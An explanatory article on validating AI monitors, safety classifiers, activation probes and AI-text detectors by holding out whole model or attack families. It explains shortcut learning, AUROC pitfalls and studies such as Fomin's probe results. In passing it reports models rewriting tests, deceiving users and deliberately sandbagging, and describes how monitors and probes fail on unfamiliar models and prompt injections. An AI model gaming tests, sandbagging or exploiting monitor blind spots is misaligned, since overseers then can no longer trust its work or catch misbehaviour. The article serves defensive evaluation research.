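# Holding out whole model families when validating monitors and safety classifiers

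## What is a held-out-family test, and what does it test?

In a held-out-family test, developers of software that monitors AI models set aside every example from one line of models, or from one kind of attack. They train the software on the remaining examples and measure how well it works on the ones they set aside. Companies that run large language models use this kind of software to screen incoming requests, outgoing replies and, increasingly, what the models do in between. They train most of it on examples from only a few models and a few known kinds of attack.

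Developers run held-out-family tests because they usually have to build monitors and safety classifiers before the models and attacks these will face exist. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access to the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on the company's own safeguards, starts from the premise that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. Developers can't test on future models, so the easiest substitute is an existing model that they kept out of the monitor's or classifier's training. It is still an open question whether results on this substitute predict future performance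 well enough to make the test a standard requirement, either for all monitors and classifiers or only for some kinds.

### Detectors and their relatives

A *detector* is any system that scores text or model activity as acceptable or not. Monitors, safety classifiers and probes are all detectors.

A *monitor* reads a model's reasoning, actions or output and flags misbehaviour by that model. For example, a model asked to fix a program so that it passes its tests might rewrite the tests instead. Reasoning models write out their working, the *chain of thought*, before they answer, and this may explicitly include the plan to tamper with the tests. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that, by reading chains of thought, the company has caught models subverting tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*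 (2025) points out that successful monitoring depends on the monitored model as well as the monitor, because some models' reasoning may be harder to understand than others'. The same monitor can therefore do worse on a new model.

A *safety classifier* flags harmful requests, harmful replies, or *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. For example, if a chatbot service blocks a request for help with a chemical weapon before any answer appears, a safety classifier may well have triggered the block.

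A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trains a probe on the activations $h$ at one layer of the model, taken at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's message. Training fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, is high for malicious prompts and low for benign ones. Probes add very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's internal traffic that has activation probes at the bottom layer and a language model as reviewer in the layer above.

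Two other kinds of scoring model raise the same problem, although developers use them mostly for training. A *reward model* scores replies, and developers use the scores to train another model or to select its output. For example, it might give 2.1 to a clear answer to a question about a tax form and 0.4 to a muddled one, and training then pushes the chatbot toward the clear one. A *verifier* judges whether another model's answer is correct, for instance whether "7/2" matches the "3.5" in an answer key.

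Real misbehaviour by models is hard to collect in quantity, so researchers often deliberately train models to have a known bad behaviour and test detectors on them. They call such a model a *model organism*.

### Three places where a family can be new

A *model family* is a set of models that share a developer and a line of descent, such as the different sizes and versions of Llama or of Qwen, though researchers can disagree about the boundaries between families. An *attack family* is a set of attacks that work by the same mechanism or come from the same source.

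A detector can involve model families in three roles, and one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested has a model in each. The *monitored model*, whose text or activations the detector evaluates, is Claude Opus 4. The *base model*, which the developers trained further into a classifier, is Claude Haiku 4.5. The *generator* is the model or program that produced the examples, in this case the synthetic data on which Anthropic trained the classifier. Each of the three can change without the others, so the meaning of "unseen family" depends on which one is new.

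If Anthropic used this classifier to monitor another developer's model, that model's replies, both harmful and harmless, might differ in style and layout from those in the training data. Cunningham and colleagues make a small change of this kind in one of their comparisons, where the older safeguard protects Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one protects Claude Opus 4. They judge that the difference between the models hardly matters, because earlier work had found that the robustness of the whole system depends mostly on that of the classifier. They may be right, but both models are Claude models, so the comparison provides no evidence about a model from outside the family.

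A test can instead use a new generator, so that the attacks or sample conversations come from a program or model that supplied nothing to the training set. The monitored model can stay the same. For a classifier that reads only users' requests, the generator is nearly all that matters, since the monitored model has not yet written anything. A model can also contribute to the training set by labelling examples. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small safety classifier trained on a public dataset, WildGuardTrain, plus labels from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the type of harm and the jailbreak strategy in each unsafe example. Because GPT-4.1's judgements helped to shape this classifier, calling the GPT family "held out" in a later test on text from GPT models would stretch the term.

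The base model is the easiest of the three to overlook. Many safety classifiers are themselves lightly retrained language models. According to *TRACE* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, all built on Qwen3 and trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and replies. When it screens a Qwen chatbot, the two models are related even if the training data included nothing from Qwen models. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) accounts for this in its choice of comparison classifiers, using one built on Mistral because the study also examines a Mistral model, and one built on Gemma to represent a different family. For the base model, an "unseen" family is one unrelated to the base. To test for an effect, researchers can compare the detector's errors on models related to its base with its errors on unrelated models, or rebuild the same detector on another base.

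Base models are trained on a great deal of text before anyone turns them into detectors, which further complicates held-out-family tests. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of models that triage suspected attacks on websites, compares two kinds of detector. If a detector is trained on labelled attacks, leaving out an attack family removes it from training and from every later adjustment. If the detector is an off-the-shelf language model, leaving out the family may remove nothing. The study fits only two things to such a model, a rescaling of its scores that keeps their order and a cut-off taken from harmless traffic, so the model's decision on any given request is the same whichever family the researchers leave out. Whether the family is new to the model depends on its original training data, which the providers do not document in full.

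With probes, the base model and the monitored model are the same. The weights of a probe fitted to Llama's activations are meaningless when applied to Gemma's, so researchers have to train a new probe for Gemma. They can still hold out the source of the text that the model processes, or check whether the same recipe works on another family, as Fomin does with four models from three families. The second test is useful, but it does not show that an existing probe will still work after a change of model.

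### Leaving one family out

Developers normally divide the labelled examples for a detector into three parts. They fit the detector to the *training set* and use the *validation set* to choose between versions and adjust settings. They leave the *test set* untouched until the end, then use it to compute the score they report.

The usual method is a *random split*, which assigns examples to the three parts at random, with perhaps 80% for training and 10% for each of the others. If the collection contains transcripts from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, all four will appear in every part. A random split therefore estimates how well the detector will do on new transcripts from model families already in its training data.

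A *held-out-family test* uses a model family or attack family that contributed nothing to training, to tuning or to the choice of cut-off. With several families to hand, developers can give each a turn, a procedure known as leave-one-family-out testing. For $K$ families $F_1, \dots, F_K$, they train $K$ detectors:

$$\text{result}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{-i},\, F_i\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, K$$

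Here $f_{-i}$ is the detector trained on every family except $F_i$, and the metric is whatever score the developers care about. In the example above, the developers train one detector on Qwen, Gemma and Mistral and test it on Llama, then train another on Llama, Gemma and Mistral and test it on Qwen, and so on for four results. Fomin uses the same formula with whole datasets in place of families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies the procedure to four families of attack that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. In each round, one family appears only in the test set. The researchers split the other three 80 to 20 between training and validation, and they split the harmless prompts separately so that none appears in more than one set.

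An evaluation should report each of the $K$ results separately. For example, recall of 95%, 95%, 95% and 35% averages 80%, which doesn't describe any of the four families. Readers who see only the average can't tell that the monitor misses most of the positives from one family.

Leave-one-family-out testing produces $K$ detectors, each trained without one family. If a developer then trains a final detector on all $K$ families and deploys it, that detector has never been tested on an unfamiliar family. The test results are evidence about the data collection, architecture and training method used to build it. If the developer instead keeps one family out of training permanently, the test applies to the deployed detector, but that detector has less training data.

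### What the scores measure

Most detectors produce a score and flag a case when its score is above a *threshold* that somebody has to choose. *Recall* is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable cases that it flags.

Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, each score 1,000 bad cases and 1,000 acceptable ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for the acceptable cases have the same distribution for both detectors.

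| Score | Bad cases, detector A | Bad cases, detector B | Acceptable cases, either detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 200 | 915 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 750 | 0 | 40 |
| Below 0.5 | 50 | 85 | 950 |

At a threshold of 0.9, each detector wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 acceptable cases, a false-positive rate of 1%. Detector A's recall is 20% and detector B's is 91.5%. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-positive rate rises to 5%, A's recall rises to 95%, and B's stays at 91.5%.

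Papers often summarise a detector with a number that needs no threshold. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random acceptable one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It follows from the table if two cases in the same row count as a coin flip. For detector A, a bad case in the top row beats the 99% of acceptable cases in lower rows and half of the 1% in its own, and the other rows work likewise:

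$$0.20 \times 0.995 + 0.75 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.475 \approx 0.95$$

For detector B, the sum is $0.915 \times 0.995 + 0.085 \times 0.475$, which is also about 0.95. Detector B therefore has about the same AUROC as the first detector, even though the first misses four in five bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate over all possible thresholds. The strip between 0% and 1% false positives is a hundredth of the curve's width, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught nothing in that strip and everything outside it would have an AUROC of 0.99. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied a related problem, guessing whether a given record was part of a model's training data, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They objected to the AUROC because it averages over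 every false-positive rate, including those above 50%, at which nobody would run such a classifier. They recommend reporting recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

Low false-positive rates matter because bad cases are usually scarce. If one in a thousand of a million conversations is bad, a 1% false-positive rate gives the operator 9,990 false alarms, and a 5% rate gives nearly 50,000, to find at most 1,000 bad conversations. Detector A's high recall at the lower threshold is therefore of little use to anyone who has to read the alarms.

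Developers set a threshold by scoring a set of acceptable cases and picking the value that only a chosen share of them exceeds. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) uses a share of 5% for comparison with earlier work and a stricter 1% for detectors in real use. Cunningham and colleagues set one of their thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots.

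A verifier's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Some papers call this the false-positive rate, where "positive" means "judged correct". If wrong answers are the cases to catch and rejecting one counts as flagging it, the false acceptance rate is 1 minus recall.

A detector can get worse on a new model family in two ways, and only one of them changes the AUROC. The detector may rank bad cases above acceptable ones less reliably, which lowers the AUROC. Or all the scores may shift while the ranking stays the same. Suppose detector B is used on a new monitored model and every score is half what it was before. The order of the cases has not changed, so the AUROC within the new family is still 0.95. But no score now exceeds 0.5, so with the threshold at 0.9, recall drops from 91.5% to zero. If the scores had shifted upward instead, false alarms would have increased.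 A held-out-family test catches a shift in either direction only if the developers fix the threshold beforehand, on other families.

Which of these errors can show up depends on what the developers held out. Holding out an attack family mostly tests recall, because the harmless traffic usually stays the same kind. *Escalate or Close*, for example, uses harmless requests for training and for setting thresholds in every round. When developers hold out a monitored model, its acceptable output is unfamiliar too, so the false-positive rate is as uncertain as the recall.

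## Why can an ordinary test split mislead?

If an example's source reveals its label, a detector can score perfectly on a random split without learning anything about misbehaviour.

### Models A, B and C

Suppose a developer wants a monitor that catches sabotage in coding work. Real sabotage is rare, so the developer instructs model A to sabotage 1,000 tasks and labels those transcripts bad. The developer then takes 1,000 transcripts of model B's everyday work and labels them good. Model A happens to open its replies with "Certainly" and comment every line of code, while model B does neither.

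To keep the arithmetic simple, let the monitor compute its score from only two features:

$$\text{score} = w_s s + w_m m$$

Here $s$ is 1 if a transcript has model A's style and 0 if not, and $m$ is 1 if it contains a recognisable sign of sabotage and 0 if not. Suppose these signs appear in 70% of the bad transcripts and in none of the good ones. Training adjusts the weights $w_s$ and $w_m$ until the scores separate bad from good. Style alone separates them perfectly, while a classifier using only the signs of sabotage would miss 300 of the 1,000 bad transcripts. Training therefore puts most or all of the weight on style.

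| Detector | $w_s$ | $w_m$ | AUROC, random split | AUROC, model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mostly style | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Sabotage only | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In a random split, model A wrote every bad transcript in both the training and test sets, and model B wrote every good one, so any detector that relies on style gets a perfect test score. Suppose the developer then runs the monitor on model C, which produces both good and bad transcripts in a single style. The style feature $s$ has the same value for all of them, so a style-only detector ranks them no better than chance. It flags every transcript if model C writes like model A, and none if it writes like model B.

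A developer who picked a detector by its random-split score would reject the one that looks only for sabotage, the only one of the three whose score holds up on model C. The mostly-style detector still ranks model C's transcripts fairly well, but its threshold fails. Set at 2.5, halfway between the two models' styles, it would flag nothing from a model C that writes like model B.

Leave-one-family-out testing isn't possible with models A and B alone, because removing model A removes every bad transcript. The developer needs either good transcripts from model A and bad ones from model B, or a third model.

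The general name for this failure is *shortcut learning*. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it.

### How recognisable are the sources?

The example depends on models having recognisable styles, and they do. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each reply. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new replies, against 20% for guessing. The styles remain recognisable even when the text is altered. In a similar test with four open models, an instruction to write plain text without formatting lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Shuffling the words of each reply made little difference, and accuracy stayed above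 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the replies. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

Models can also be identified from their actions as agents. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used clicks, scrolls and timing to identify which of 14 models was browsing a website, but their classifier's accuracy fell to near chance when the same models ran inside different agent software. The source that a detector recognises may therefore be the combination of a model and its agent software.

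Real datasets can come close to the pattern of models A and B. METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models. All of its prompted examples of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, come from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR chose it because Anthropic's interface showed the model's raw reasoning, and because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models far less often followed the instructions to underperform. To guard against one shortcut, METR had another model remove any mention of those instructions from the reasoning. It also had all the other reasoning edited in the same way, so that traces of editing would not mark the bad transcripts.

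METR's own monitors are general-purpose language models that were given a prompt, not trained on these labels, so they couldn't have learned a shortcut from them. Telling the monitors which model had produced a transcript didn't change how well they detected sandbagging. But if someone trained a detector on MALT without matching good and bad transcripts by model, it could learn to recognize Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of bad behavior.

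The clearest controlled experiment on this mechanism comes from medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two systems combined, but 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana.

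The network got its high pooled score largely by telling the hospitals apart. Its AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached 0.861, because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH.

Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network scored about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the two training hospitals. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose on pooled images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. The correlation between source and label was therefore enough to inflate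 the internal score.

### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin ran the equivalent test on probes for malicious prompts. The study combines 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The harmless prompts come from sources such as Enron's email archive and collections of everyday instructions.

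As a baseline, Fomin used *cross-validation*, which divides the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and rotates until each part has served as the test set. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. It scored 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, but those prompts come from the same sources as the training data. Fomin then merged a dataset of 114 prompts into a near-identical larger one, held out one whole dataset at a time, and pooled the scores from the 17 rounds. AUROC fell to 0.912. The drop was similar or larger on the other three models.

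| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation makes the four probes look interchangeable, although the held-out results are up to nine points apart.

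Individual datasets vary even more. For the six with official test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points higher on those sets than with the dataset held out. These gaps are approximate because the two figures cover different samples of prompts. With each dataset held out, the Llama probe passed 99.6% of the harmless prompts in Dolly but caught only 42.8% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench. In InjecAgent, a dataset of injections that reach an agent through its tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the injections and the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught 0%.

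The probe's 0% recall on InjecAgent may be partly due to the threshold. Fomin used a fixed threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold for an individual dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. InjecAgent contains no harmless prompts, so AUROC can't be calculated for it, and we can't tell whether the probe ranked these attacks badly or just scored them all too low for the threshold.

### Looking for the shortcuts

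To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin trained another set on the output of a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or garbled characters. The probe gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$, and Fomin measured how well that weight survives the removal of a dataset:

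$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the feature's weight after retraining without dataset $i$. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.06 when three datasets are left out in turn, its *retention* is $0.06/2.0 = 0.03$, which means nearly all of its weight depended on one dataset. A negative value means the feature switched from counting as evidence of an attack to counting as evidence against one, or the reverse.

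Fomin labelled a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. These figures depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the figure rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. The formula also takes the worst case over all the datasets, so it can label a useful feature a shortcut. For example, if only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tables, a feature that detects such attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is held out.

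Other measurements show that shortcuts were readily available to the probes. A classifier trained on the sparse features identified the dataset that a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But this doesn't prove that the probes used the shortcuts. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features found on Llama, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

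Fomin also tried seven standard remedies from research on domain generalisation, which aims to make classifiers work on new kinds of data, but none closed the gap. Giving small datasets more weight, or balancing the categories of attack, lowered held-out accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. Balancing the two classes within each dataset had no effect. Training the classifier against an adversary trained to identify the dataset added 0.4 points, but the effects on individual datasets were erratic. Zeroing the 22 shortcut features on Gemma added 0.7 points.

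The most informative failure came from deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Evidently, some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that probes use surface cues, because they changed the cues directly. In *False Sense of Security*, they trained each probe on one harmless and one malicious dataset, as with models A and B. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from those datasets, but between 0% and 43% on two unfamiliar malicious datasets.

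They then kept the phrasing of malicious prompts but made the content harmless, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these prompts, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had been responding largely to phrasing.

### How much of the gap is real?

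One objection to Fomin's 8.4-point gap is that six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In cross-validation, a classifier can label prompts from these 11 datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from, so the baseline may be unusually inflated. An appendix therefore repeats the comparison on the six datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Excluding one that is 95% malicious, the other five have an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2, so single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation.

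The other objection is that the pooled AUROC can fall below 1 even when every probe ranks its own dataset perfectly. A separately trained probe scores each held-out dataset, and these probes may use different scales. Suppose one probe gives 0.1 to a harmless prompt and 0.3 to a malicious one, while another, tested on another dataset, gives 0.5 and 0.9. Each probe has an AUROC of 1. When the scores are pooled, the malicious prompt at 0.3 ranks below the harmless one at 0.5, so one of the four comparisons between a malicious and a harmless prompt is wrong and the AUROC drops to 0.75.

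Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls pooling "very risky" because it can bias the AUROC badly downward. Forman and Scholz warned in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that papers and software packages compute the AUROC in incompatible ways, usually without discussing the details.

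Single-class datasets can make the bias worse. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes how holding out examples of one class shifts the balance of the training data toward the other. In Fomin's collection, holding out the 10,000 malicious prompts in the Mosscap dataset lowers the malicious share of the training data from 47% to 41%. A probe trained on the remainder will tend to give lower scores, and the prompts it is tested on are all malicious. Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training, which should cancel most of this effect, but equal weighting doesn't put the scores of 17 probes on a common scale.

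Some of Fomin's other figures give a rough idea of how much pooling matters. For the sparse-feature probes on Llama, the separate AUROCs on mixed datasets averaged 0.867, while the pooled AUROC was 0.838. The two figures cover different datasets and come from slightly different training settings, so the three-point difference is only suggestive. Pooling probably accounts for part of the 8.4 points. It can't explain poor results within a single dataset, where all the scores come from one probe. AUROCs on single datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

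Later studies found similar losses. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and five probe designs. AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, and accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%.

*Geometry-Lite* (2026) held out each of seven safety benchmarks in turn, using activations from nine models, and reports the AUROC for each benchmark separately. With ToxicChat held out, the AUROC ranged from 0.751 to 0.877 depending on the method. It also found that the ranking of methods can change. Probes with carefully optimised boundaries did better on familiar benchmarks, but a simpler method based on the average activations of each class matched them on unfamiliar ones. As in the example of models A and B, a developer who relied on the ordinary test would have chosen a method for an advantage that disappears on unfamiliar benchmarks.

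Fomin also held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, which lowered the pooled AUROC by another 2.8 points. Among the attack categories, direct harmful requests accounted for almost all of the loss, with accuracy falling from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets in that category resemble each other, so when Fomin held out only one, the probe had still trained on a similar one. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, accuracy dropped by a point or less, apparently because training on other datasets of the same kind of attack had helped the probe little.

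### From datasets to model families

The same mechanism should apply to model families, since they are also recognisable sources. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, saw a similar effect when they trained models to prefer safe replies. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the good reply in each pair and the model in training wrote the bad one. A simple classifier could separate the two sets of replies, and the training loss fell to almost zero within a few steps, yet the resulting models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. Models became safest when they wrote both replies in each pair themselves. The researchers conclude that training on mixed sources rewarded superficial differences in style.

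The 8-to-16-point gap doesn't carry over to held-out model families. Datasets differ in topic, layout, type of attack and often in what their makers counted as malicious. If a developer gives the same tasks to Llama and Qwen and labels the transcripts by the same rules, most of those differences disappear, and the gap could be much smaller. It could also be larger if the new family misbehaves in ways that the others don't. Fomin's study doesn't show which is more likely, because its four language models only read the prompts, so the probes were never tested on the output of an unfamiliar model.

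Developers also have more control over model families than over a collection of public datasets. They can collect the same proportion of good and bad transcripts from every family, so that recognising the family no longer reveals the label. Zech and colleagues' experiment with balanced hospitals suggests that this would remove much of the problem, but the gap on Fomin's mixed datasets suggests that some of it may remain.

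A held-out family exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that family. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied networks trained on images of COVID-19 patients that all came from one collection and other images that all came from another. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. The remaining half still relied partly on shortcuts, because some irrelevant cues, such as patient positioning, also differed between sick and healthy patients in the new hospitals.

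The same could happen with monitors. If developers get bad transcripts by instructing every model to sabotage its work, and those instructions also make every model write longer replies, a monitor that only measures length will pass the test on every held-out family. To catch this problem, developers would have to control for the suspected cue, for example by comparing good and bad transcripts of equal length.

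## What happens when detectors of AI-written text meet a new model family?

Fomin's datasets only stand in for model families, but researchers who build detectors of AI-written text have held out real families for years. These detectors judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text, usually for teachers, publishers or moderators. For them, machine-written texts are the bad cases and human-written texts are the acceptable ones. The detectors tend to lose a few points of accuracy on an unfamiliar model family and far more on an unfamiliar kind of text.

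### Leaving out one family of seven

MAGE, a benchmark from 2024, contains human-written texts from ten sources, or *domains*, including Reddit debates, Yelp reviews, short stories and scientific papers. It also contains texts by 27 models from seven families: LLaMA, OPT, FLAN-T5, GLM-130B, OpenAI's GPT models, and the models of two open research groups, BigScience and EleutherAI. One of its tests holds out each model family in turn, and another holds out each domain in turn.

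Han, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MD-ProTector*, tested five detector designs on held-out model families and, separately, on held-out domains. The simplest design is a plain classifier, a language model with 125 million parameters trained further to label texts as human or machine. They excluded the held-out family or domain from both the training and validation data, and used the validation data to set the threshold before testing.

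| Test texts | Machine text flagged | Human text recognised | Average of the two | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar families and domains | 98.4% | 83.2% | 90.8% | 0.984 |
| New family (mean of 7 tests) | 93.7% | 85.9% | 89.8% | 0.970 |
| New domain (mean of 10 tests) | 98.9% | 37.0% | 68.0% | 0.893 |

On a new model family, the plain classifier's average score across human-written and machine-written text, the paper's main measure, fell by one point. The share of machine-written texts it missed rose about fourfold, from 1.6% to 6.3%, but a small improvement on human text offset most of that loss in the average. The other four designs did better on familiar data but declined more on the new family. Their averages fell by 3 to 4 points and their recall on machine-written text by 6.5 to 8.2 points.

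Some families were much harder than others for the plain classifier.

| Held-out family | Machine text flagged | Human text recognised | Average of the two | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 99.8% | 84.3% | 92.0% | 0.994 |
| GLM-130B | 97.2% | 86.1% | 91.6% | 0.983 |
| LLaMA | 96.9% | 85.7% | 91.3% | 0.982 |
| OPT | 95.3% | 86.5% | 90.9% | 0.976 |
| BigScience | 97.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% | 0.978 |
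| OpenAI | 82.9% | 92.7% | 87.8% | 0.953 |
| FLAN-T5 | 86.5% | 83.6% | 85.0% | 0.927 |

FLAN-T5 is the worst family by average and by AUROC, although the classifier missed more of OpenAI's texts. The classifier trained without OpenAI's models flagged fewer texts of every kind, including only 7% of the human ones, compared with 16% for the classifier trained without FLAN-T5. The paper also gives error rates at the threshold that would flag exactly 5% of the human texts in each test, which correspond to recall of 79% on OpenAI's texts, 67% on FLAN-T5's and 99% on EleutherAI's.

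### New domains cost more

When Han and colleagues held out a domain, the plain classifier still caught nearly all the machine-written text but also flagged 63% of the human text. On a collection of five-sentence stories, it flagged 92% of the human-written ones. All five designs lost 15 to 23 points on average, several times what they lost on a new model family.

In some domains, most of the errors came from a poorly set threshold. On technology news, for instance, the classifier flagged 75% of the human-written texts, but its AUROC was 0.942, and a threshold that flagged 5% of the human texts would still have caught 81% of the machine-written ones. On news summaries from the XSum dataset, the scores separated human-written from machine-written texts poorly. AUROC was 0.704, and a threshold with the same 5% false-positive rate would have caught less than 4% of the machine-written texts.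 New labelled examples from the domain could correct a bad threshold with little work, but poor separation would require retraining the detector.

More recent generators show the same pattern. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter detector to write a short rationale before its verdict. Its training texts came from people and eight models, and it correctly classified about 95.3% of new texts from the same sources. Su and colleagues then changed model family and domain together by having models from four new families rewrite 150 human-written passages from each of three new domains. They measured the detector's accuracy on the originals and the rewrites.

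| Generator | EU law | Emails | Consumer complaints | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 99.0% | 85.3% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 85.0% | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| Mercury 2 | 95.7% | 85.0% | 92.3% | 91.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 99.0% | 85.3% | 96.7% | 93.7% |

Mean accuracy differs by at most 3 points across the four families, while accuracy for a single generator differs by up to 14 points across domains. Even for Mercury 2, which doesn't produce text one word after another as the others do, accuracy was only 2 or 3 points lower. Accuracy on emails is almost identical for all four generators. The four tests share the same 150 human-written emails, so the most likely explanation is that the detector misclassified many of them as machine-written.

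### Why some studies report larger losses

Some published results on new generators look much worse than these, but several of them measure a different task. In *OpenTuringBench*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) trained detectors on news articles by people and seven open models, then tested them on an eighth model, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. Their F1 scores combine recall with *precision*, the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. When the task was to name a text's author, the trained detectors' F1 fell from about 0.99 to between 0.49 and 0.66, but Yi was not one of the authors they had learned to name. The three best detectors scored at least 0.998 on Yi when they only had to tell human from machine text.

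F1 can also fall because the mix of texts has changed. One of the simpler methods in the study measures how uncertain a language model is about each next word. Its F1 for telling human from machine dropped from 0.937 on the familiar models to 0.680 on Yi, but it flagged almost every text in both tests. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to $p$, the share of machine-written texts in the test set, which gives

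$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Machine-written texts made up seven eighths of the familiar test set and about half of the Yi test set. The formula gives 0.93 for the familiar set and 0.67 for the Yi set, so the lower share of machine-written texts accounts for nearly all of the apparent loss.

For some detectors in the same study, changing a setting on familiar models hurt recall more than switching to a new model. *Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks its words. When La Cava and Tagarelli raised it to 1.0 on the seven familiar models, the recall of a detector that OpenAI originally built to identify GPT-2's text fell from 77% to 12%. Its recall on Yi, the new model, was 83%. The best detectors still caught at least 97% of the texts at the higher temperature.

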